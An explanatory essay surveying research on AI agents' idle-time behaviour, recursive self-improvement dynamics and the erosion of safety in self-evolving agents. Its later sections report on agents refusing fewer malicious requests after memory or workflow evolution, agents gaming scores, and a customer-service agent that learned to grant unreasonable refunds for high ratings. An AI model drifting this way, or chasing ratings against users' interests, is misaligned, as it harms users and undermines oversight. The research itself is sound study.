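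Agents can use even short waits. *IdleSpec* (2026) has an agent draft several possible next steps while it waits for a tool's result, then choose among them or combine them once the result arrives. For longer waits, *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts an unsupervised session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent picks its own tasks from built-in routines for maintenance and self-improvement. Its policy allows it to create tools but not to publish, pay for things or make destructive changes.

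GenericAgent chooses the tasks, but its developers decided when it would start and what it could choose from. This seems typical. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) assessed three task agents (Claude Code, Manus and Hermes) and traced all their idle-time activity to schedules set by users or, for Hermes, to a nightly self-improvement cycle. Without those triggers, the activity would stop. For agents like these, the settings can tell a forecaster more than the model can about how long an agent will spend learning.

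### What agents do when nobody sets a task

A few researchers have given agents neither a schedule nor a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six then-frontier models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. The prompt told the agent, "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agent had a persistent memory and could message a human operator, who replied only when contacted. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote itself a note that opened the next cycle.

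Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

- **Systematic production (seven runs).** The agent set itself a project and worked through it. One o3 agent studied ant colonies, devised a search algorithm with "negative pheromones", wrote code for it and found four bugs without being able to run it.
- **Methodological self-inquiry (four runs).** The agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted the first thing it would do in the next cycle, got it wrong, and designed a broader prediction.
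- **Recursive conceptualization (seven runs).** The agent wrote philosophy about its own nature, often in terms it had made up.

The choice depended heavily on the model. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs were productive and all three Opus runs were philosophical, while Grok's three runs each followed a different pattern. No agent asked for more capabilities.

Szeider also had each of the six models rate all 18 histories on a ten-point scale of apparent experience, from none to full human-like awareness. Their ratings were only weakly correlated (0.23), and the same history could receive a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. The ratings measured whether the agent seemed to have experiences, so the disagreement doesn't show that the three patterns are unreliable. But it does make a model's rating of another agent's apparent experience poor evidence about what that agent will do.

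Agents' reports about themselves have a similar weakness. In the lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) described giving four models an impossible task and a tool that supposedly restored their "equilibrium" but did nothing. After using it, they rated the task about 1.2 points less unpleasant on a seven-point scale. A forecaster still has to check how much time an agent spends on a subject it calls fascinating.

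In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed an agent to invent its own tasks. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the paper reports observations without measurements. The agent solved its tasks well but chose them poorly. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for perfect squares, all common programming exercises. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. If it failed to record that it had finished a task, it set itself the same one in the next run.

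Better record-keeping reduced the repetition, so the scaffold had caused some of it. The scaffold may also have affected the patterns Szeider found. *Does AI Get Bored?* describes an informal test in which Kellogg told models they had ten hours to use as they liked, then replied to every message with only the time remaining. Most soon repeated themselves. Opus 4.1 had philosophised in all three of Szeider's runs, but in Kellogg's test it kept trying to find out what the user needed. GPT-5 set itself projects in both settings. In one of Kellogg's conversations, it planned and carried out a routine of inventing a programming language, writing a story and doing memory exercises.

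### Newer models with more to do

In the closest thing to a repeat on 2026 models, *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. The researchers reset it every hour, but the agents kept their notes. The agents built towers, invented sports and ran physics experiments. One of them spent 25 consecutive sessions arranging blocks into pictures.

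This study, unlike those from 2025, tested whether the agents had learned anything from the activity. The team gave experienced agents and fresh copies one hour on each of four goals. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 fresh ones. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for fresh ones. The two groups differed little in building a single tall tower.

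The agents kept what they learned in their notes. Most had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's memory, its average fell from six towers to two. Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Another agent had recorded a false belief that stacking blocks by hand was unreliable, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted that note. The picture-making agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one.

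The agents' instructions described them as curious and easily bored, but five more Opus agents without that description took up a similar range of activities. The model made a bigger difference. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things with the same instructions, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files.

Free time looks much less productive in *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), where ten mostly small or older models received the files of a fictional public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing. In 1,800 runs with no set task, agents read the records 96.9% of the time but produced a document or chose a task of their own only 18.7% of the time. Across all the runs, including those with a task, agents spent more than a quarter of their steps rereading files. The share of open-ended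 runs that produced something ranged from 0% for one model to 90% for another, whose output was mostly filler. The agents couldn't ask a user questions, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they said they needed an instruction, so some of the apparent idleness may have been waiting.

*OpenLife* (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for a long period. They mostly reacted to people and to one another and started little themselves, partly because their scaffold didn't support sustained work of their own. An agent that does act without instructions may just be following cues. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a meaningless string partway through a job, and GPT-5.6-Sol still took an ordinary action in 81.3%, 36.7% and 94.6% of its responses in three simulated environments. What looks like a self-chosen project could be the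 most obvious continuation of what is already in the agent's files.

### From free time to a forecast

These experiments give more evidence about what an agent would study than about how much. They suggest that what an agent studies depends on the model and scaffold, so results for one combination may not hold for another. Kozachek and Srivastava could check this directly because the same ten models had also run in a nearly empty set of folders. The models that produced most in one setting tended to produce most in the other (a rank correlation of 0.79), but how often a model read the available files hardly carried over (0.19).

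The island experiment comes closest to measuring how much an agent gains from study. But its comparison group had no practice, so it can't show whether 30 hours of free activity helps more than 30 hours of assigned exercises. Thirty hours is also a lot of preparation for a one-hour test, and would be worthwhile only if the agent had many similar tasks ahead.

How much time an agent would choose to spend on learning remains unmeasured, because none of these agents had other work competing for its time. Most of the scaffolds also prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped, so the researchers set the total hours. A better test would give an agent the same kind of work with 50 hours available and then with 200, and let it divide the time between working and learning. If it studied more when it had longer, it would be treating learning as an investment, and forecasters could expect self-study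 to grow as jobs get longer. If it studied for the same few hours either way, its study time would more likely reflect habit or its prompt.

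## Do small improvements compound or fade out?

Suppose an agent's first round of self-modification makes it about 5% better at its work. More exactly, the round multiplies its ability by e^0.05, so the logarithm of its ability rises by 0.05. If each later round's log gain is r times the one before, the total log gain after n rounds is

0.05 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

The table shows how many times its starting ability the agent has reached:

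| Rounds | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 2.22 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 2.72 | 17.5 |

With r = 0.8, the gains fade, and ability never passes 1.29 times its starting level. With r = 1, ability grows exponentially, and with r = 1.1 it grows faster than exponentially. The same calculation applies to anything that carries over between rounds, including a bad habit.

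The three cases look almost alike at first. If the agent initially solved 50% of the tasks on a test, and its score rose in proportion to its ability, it would score 56.5%, 58.1% or 59.0% after three rounds. On a 60-task test, like the one the DGM used to screen new agents, the typical chance error is about 6 points. Distinguishing r = 0.8 from r = 1.1 with much confidence would take roughly 1,500 tasks. The value of r may also change from round to round.

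Improvements can add up to a large gain even when the ratio is below one. With r = 0.98, the gains fade so slowly that ability levels off at about 12 times its starting level.

### The original argument

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires r to stay at or above one for a long time. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers how it might fail. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the gains compound to only about 21% in total, even if the series never ends.

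Chalmers still thinks the thesis has some plausibility. Small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what someone designs. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have produced nothing important. The thesis also doesn't have to hold forever, since a hundred generations or so would be enough.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, though he warns that intelligence need not behave like uranium. In the reactor, each neutron produced an average of k more neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. Once k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

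He describes three cases for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below one).** Most search problems need exponentially more computing power for each steady step in performance, so reinvested gains soon dwindle.
- **Combustion (k slightly above one).** AI adds to an economy that already grows exponentially by reinvesting, and growth speeds up gradually.
- **Explosion (k far above one).** AI can reinvest its gains in its own size, speed and algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains.

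Fermi could calculate in advance when the uranium reaction would sustain itself. Nobody understands AI research well enough to make a similar calculation, so recent work tries to break the ratio into measurable parts.

### The elasticity model

Cunningham and colleagues model the larger loop, in which AI helps to build its successors. Their baseline model has these variables:

- **Algorithmic efficiency (A)** measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
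- **Capabilities (C)** depend on A and on the computing power used in training (T).
- **The rate of algorithmic improvement (Ȧ)** depends on human researchers (L), on C, and on A itself.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If raising capabilities by 1% speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.5%, that elasticity is 0.5.

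There are two feedback loops. In the self-feedback loop, A directly affects its own rate of change, Ȧ, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. In the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable models, which find better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency gives 0.8% more capability, and 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 0.5%, the core loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

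With human labour and training compute held fixed, efficiency keeps accelerating if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where ε(Ȧ, A) is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, and so on. The threshold is one because the percentage growth rate is Ȧ/A, which rises only if Ȧ grows by a larger percentage than A. With a self-feedback loop of 0.3 and a core loop of 0.4, the total is 0.7, so progress continues but its growth rate falls. If research came to respond twice as strongly to better models, the core loop would be 0.8 and the total 1.1, and growth would speed up.

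To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of efficiency on capabilities > 1

They put the first term at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model one index point better must make research at least 15% more productive.

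Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. That is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, and the paper considers even this too high. At 15% per point, research productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

The paper concludes that AI progress is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but the margin is thin. It also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research inputs still tripled, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But research inputs may have grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve.

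### The recursive reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar threshold by asking what happens to one extra bit of progress. He measures capability x on a logarithmic scale and writes its growth as

ẋ = b × f(x) × e^Φ

Here b is the baseline pace set by people, money and chips, f(x) falls as research gets harder, and Φ is the help AI gives. That help depends on how capable AI was a little earlier, because a better model takes time to train and put to work.

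Suppose a lucky discovery raises capability by a small amount ξ above its expected path. It uses up some of the easier progress, which slows further research by a fraction σξ. A better AI could also speed up research by a fraction aξ, but only a share χ of that benefit survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The lead therefore grows if χa is larger than σ, and it shrinks if χa is smaller. The recursive reproduction number is the ratio of the two:

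R = χa / σ

The elasticity condition is the same comparison. It holds exactly when the core loop divided by one minus the self-feedback loop exceeds one. The core loop corresponds to χa, and one minus the self-feedback loop corresponds to σ.

R differs from the r in the opening example, which is the size of one gain divided by the size of the gain before it. If σ = 2, a = 6 and χ = 0.5, then R = 1.5. A log gain of 0.05 then makes research 10% harder but gives it 15% more help, so the next gain is about 0.053, and r is only about 1.05.

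This is why Burtsev argues that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. The effect of each gain on the next is proportional to the gain itself, so it starts small, and the delay in Φ hides it for longer. By contrast, if a company buys enough chips to double its baseline pace, r jumps to about 2 for one round while R stays the same. Any acceleration that AI companies have measured so far could come from either self-amplification or added computing power.

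Burtsev also simulates different strengths of feedback. He puts human-level AI halfway to the model's capability ceiling and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. He sets the timescale without feedback to match expert surveys. The other values are illustrative, so the simulated dates are not forecasts.

| Feedback strength, a | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
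| 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5 |

With a = 0.5, R never reaches one, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With a = 3, R rises slightly above one and falls back below it before human-level AI arrives. Research gets much harder near the ceiling, so every period of amplification in the model ends. A new kind of AI could raise the ceiling and start another.

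### If ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easiest ideas are found first. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because companies spent far more labour and money on them. Having an AI do the research doesn't replenish the easy ideas, and even a slow decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

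Thorstad questions the claim that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by several orders of magnitude. He doesn't call this impossible, but he thinks such an unusual claim needs much stronger evidence than it has. He finds little support in Chalmers's Turing example, because it is a single case from the start of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still to be made. He also thinks the example shows a difference in design skill rather than intelligence, since many people as intelligent as Turing could not have done what he did.

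The usual reply accepts that ideas get harder to find. Chips kept improving because research effort grew, and in a self-improvement loop the progress itself supplies more effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues on these grounds that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simple formula for the case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then doubles the amount of AI labour, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to

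A^(λ − β)

where λ is the return to extra research labour and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%. If β = 0.9, each doubling lowers it by about 13%.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same condition and estimates that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If full automation began at that pace with λ − β = 0.2, the next doublings would take 3.9 and 3.4 months, and the formula would give infinitely many doublings within about three years. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the formula must break down at some point. Thorstad's case is strongest here, because a condition that holds today may not hold for many more doublings.

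He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. The gains look linear partly because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. For the loop, the relevant measure is how much faster research goes.

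Evidence from agents mostly suggests that small improvements fade out. *CoEvoBench* (2026) tests how well models can improve an agent by revising its scaffold and retraining its underlying model. In most runs, the first version they tried produced most of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar pattern in an agent that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars, while the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agent's result comes from a single run.

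*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found more persistent progress. Its system, AIDE², rewrites a research agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher on hidden data with the same budget. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, the last at step 85. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites.

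Part of the fading may come from the tests. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) shows that gains must eventually shrink on any score with a maximum, since an agent at 78% can gain at most another 22 points. The paper also predicts plateaus on measures without a ceiling but doesn't prove they must occur. Agents may also have more room to improve when they can change more of themselves. In the longer CoEvoBench run, the only two late gains came from revising the scaffold and then retraining the model to suit it.

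### If computing power is scarce

Extra AI researchers may achieve little if they have no computers to run experiments on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, more of either input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below one, the scarce input limits the result.

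If a lab relies equally on labour and computing power, and gets 100 times as much labour but no more computing power, its research effort rises 30-fold when the elasticity of substitution between them is 2. When the elasticity is 0.5, its effort doesn't even double, however much labour it adds. In that case, Whitfill and Wu show, algorithms can improve explosively only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would cause explosive improvement, a condition they find implausible.

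The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of that shift implies an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58, so labour could replace computing quite easily.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. The largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. With this measure, the estimate dropped to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

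Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always one third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The assumption matters most for the lower estimate, because it determines the number of frontier-sized experiments. But the higher estimate falls from above one to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently.

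AI might get around the shortage of computing power by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. This helps only once unless AI keeps getting better at learning from small tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies have favoured methods that work at large scale because their computing power was growing, and would look for other methods if that growth stopped. More capable models also bring in revenue that buys more chips, although that loop is slower.

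People can also be a bottleneck if AI still can't do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes cheaper AI from more capable AI. Cheaper AI adds labour for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI also reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do.

### If experiments stay slow

Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which computing speed doubles after every two years of design work. If AI designers run on the new computers, the next doublings take one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But a training run may still take months, and factories still take time to build. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast.

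Cunningham and colleagues describe one likely result as a "growth spurt," in which AI might rapidly improve the parts of model training that are easy to test, then stall when the other parts make up most of the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

Delay alone affects how fast amplification happens, but not whether it happens. In Burtsev's model, a small lead can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. With a six-month delay, the lead takes at least ten months to double if R = 1.5, and more than three and a half years if R = 1.1. The first nuclear reactor was slow for the same reason, because it needed the 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late to sustain the reaction. Yudkowsky writes that if the immediate neutrons alone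 had given k = 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

An agent that edits its own scaffold has much shorter cycles than a company training models. AIDE² averaged about two hours per rewrite. If such an agent had an R above one, its amplification could be visible within days, so delay is a less plausible explanation for the plateaus in agent experiments.

### If the gains stay on the test

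A skill can also improve itself without improving much else. Chalmers separates a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, from the abilities people care about, such as making peace or doing science. Those other abilities grow rapidly only if they depend on the self-amplifying one. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model by splitting capabilities into narrow ones, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Whether efficiency gains accelerate depends only on the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while other work changed little.

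An agent that has only learned the quirks of its test gains neither kind. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that automatic scaffold improvement does not consistently beat spending the same budget on more computing for each answer, and that its gains carry over poorly to new tasks.

AIDE² did better on this count. On four benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites, its final agent matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years. One of these benchmarks involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the practice tasks. On another unfamiliar set of tasks, the rate at which agents gamed their scores fell from 55% to 32%. But the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the second half of the run brought no clear general improvement.

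Even a general gain in research ability may not make the agent better at improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting. It kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it did the job better than the human-built agent, and further runs were too expensive.

### What to measure

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test for a single agent. A new version must make a further improvement as large as its predecessor's with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The predecessor must also have helped produce the new version, which researchers can check by altering part of the predecessor and seeing whether the new version changes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a few such generations don't establish sustained acceleration, and recommends tracking time, resources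 and transfer to other fields alongside the gains.

The same questions need different measurements for an agent and a company:

| Question | One agent | A whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Is each gain larger than the last? | Log gain per round, on new tasks with plenty of room to improve | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, compared with growth in research inputs |
| Does the improved system improve things better? | Old and new versions edit the same code on the same budget | Controlled trials of how much research speeds up with a better model |
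| How much of each gain survives? | Share of useful changes that later versions keep | Share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model |
| How long is a cycle? | Time to propose, test and adopt a change | Time from a better model to faster research |
| What is scarce? | Results with more attempts, time or computing power | Spending on staff, experiments and AI use, and the effect of doubling each |

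Randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power would be the best way to fill in the last cell, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. They found no public data on the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI.

Measuring each company separately could miss the loop, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also gets 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Neither would amplify its gains alone, but Burtsev's method gives the pair a combined number of 1.2.

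## Can safe behaviour wear away through many small changes?

Bad habits carry over between rounds of self-modification just as gains do. Suppose each update to an agent has a 0.1% chance of introducing a harmful change that nobody notices. If the updates are independent, the chance that none of the first n is harmful is

0.999ⁿ

which is 90% after 100 updates and 37% after 1,000. An agent that writes 20 notes a day reaches 1,000 in 50 days.

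Real updates are not independent, and the dependence can help or hurt. Harmful changes may cluster in a few agents. If one agent in ten gets feedback that rewards shortcuts, and each of its updates carries a 1% risk while the other nine agents run no risk, the average risk per update is still 0.1%. But 90% of the agents now complete 1,000 updates without a harmful change, while nearly all the rest have at least one. An agent may also learn caution from a mistake, which lowers the risk of later updates.

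On the other hand, a bad note affects the work from which the agent draws its next notes, so the risk of a harmful change can grow with each update. If that risk climbs steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% per update over 1,000 updates, the chance of no harmful change falls to about 14%. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points to the selection of updates as another possible cause. If the selection rule omits a safety constraint, the omission affects every selection, so the errors tend to go in the same direction.

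### Changing each part of the agent

Shao and colleagues tested all four parts of the agent in 2025, mostly by comparing its responses to harmful requests before and after self-evolution.

To study changes to the weights, they tested models that other teams had trained on self-generated tasks, including several from Absolute Zero. All of them had become less safe, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The team then reran Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps on two small models, testing them every ten steps on 400 harmful requests, and found that safety declined gradually. Another system, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen and practises on tasks related to its recent failures. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

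The largest fall in refusals came from memory. SE-Agent, running on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and condensing its experience into strategies. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so with the strategies a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

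In a second memory experiment, the researchers looked for bad shortcuts. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one case, a user had been shot, and a medical agent responded with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Models chose an action that went against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the result shows that a misleading record can misdirect an agent, but not how often an agent would build up such a record.

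In the tool tests, the team gave agents two similar jobs in a row. For example, the first job might be to unpack an archive, for which the agent could write and save a tool, and the second to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across 25 such cases and eight models, the second job ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half of the unsafe cases the saved tool was flawed, and in the others the agent left out a safety check when it used the tool. There is no comparable figure for agents that wrote new code for the second job, so part of the 65.5% may reflect ordinary insecure programming.

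Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The model that refused most often did so only 7.28% of the time. This is a serious weakness, but an agent would have it from the start, so it is not evidence of drift.

A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow, or sequence of steps, that scored best on coding exercises. The winning workflow made three separate attempts at each problem and then had a model choose among them. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The repeated attempts and selection step may explain this drop without the model having become more willing to help. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. A selection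 step that always picked an answer over a refusal would then produce nearly the measured rate.

The researchers also tried simple fixes. They told agents with memory to treat past experience as reference material and decide for themselves, and they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the workflow's selection step.

| Experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025) | Before | After self-evolution | With the fix |
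|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: harmful shortcuts | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Each fix recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the loss. For the weights, a short round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. A warning about outside code worked much better, raising the most careful model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. The team also proposed scanning each self-made tool for flaws and having a model check it again before reuse, but did not test this.

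### Why harmless experience can make an agent less safe

SE-Agent's strategies came from fixing bugs, so it is not obvious why they would make the agent more likely to write malware. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and easily eroded, that agents rely too much on their own past experience, and that repeated feedback on finished tasks strengthens their tendency to finish tasks.

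The best evidence on the mechanism comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then tested them on harmful ones. The models' weights never changed. In one setup, where the agent had a fixed memory built from earlier tasks, unsafe behaviour increased in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three safety tests), by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

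In one of the household tests, the agent was asked to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. It retrieved notes with advice to focus on the main goal and to find the target object before acting on it. That advice is sensible for almost any chore, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to do the chore at all. The researchers examined cases in which retrieved notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that most involved this kind of bias towards carrying out the task.

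Longer inputs can also affect a model's behaviour, so the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same average length. The table shows the share of 100 harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out in a second setup, where its memory grew as it worked.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
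| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the increase. Retrieving more notes at a time also made agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

Some of the loss of safety came from the agent becoming more competent. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the switches to unsafe behaviour happened mainly because the notes helped the agent format its plan correctly. Without the notes, it would have failed at the harmful task by accident. An agent that is safe only because it makes mistakes will become less safe as it improves, even if its willingness to do harm stays the same.

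Zhao and colleagues then mixed harmful tasks into the agents' experience. Memories of carrying out these tasks made the agents even less safe. Memories of refusing them largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agents also failed more harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

An agent can unlearn a useful precaution in the same way. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model to use a programming tool on mathematics problems. Using the tool took more resources than reasoning alone but gave more reliable answers to hard problems. The researchers then had the model solve between one and five easy problems, which rarely needed the tool, before it faced hard ones. With five easy problems in its history, one trained version used the tool on 17.2% of the hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.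 The untrained model's accuracy fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%, which left the trained version less accurate than the untrained one. The experiment tested tool use rather than a safety behaviour, but a habit of double-checking a payment or asking permission could fade for the same reason, because it takes time on every occasion and seldom turns out to have been necessary.

### Steady decline and sudden collapse

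*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calculates that if safety falls by 1% per generation, too little for most monitoring to detect, 40% of it is gone after 50 generations. This assumes a constant rate of loss, but self-training experiments suggest that the loss slows down. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three models through 500 steps of self-training with Absolute Zero's method and one other. Their refusal rate on harmful requests started at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, and levelled off at 70–75%. If the loss had continued at the same proportional rate, a model that fell from 97.5% to 80% in the first 200 steps would have reached about 60% by the end.

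Memory can change behaviour much more abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, shortly before the collapse the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned that refunds lead to high ratings. A trend line through the first 50 rounds would not have predicted it. This was one simulated run with only ten requests per test, so it shows that a sudden collapse can happen but not how common it is.

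The difference probably arises because a training step usually shifts billions of weights by tiny amounts, whereas a single note, once retrieved, can influence every similar job at full strength.

Retrieving a fixed number of notes may also limit the damage. In Zhao and colleagues' runs where memory kept growing, unsafe behaviour rose quickly at first and then stayed roughly level. Their agents retrieved three notes at a time, so later notes mostly competed with earlier ones for those three places. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to 55%. The researchers describe this as a continued decline in safety, but on a test of a few hundred cases a three-point change could easily be chance. The evidence better supports the finding that none of the agents recovered on its own.

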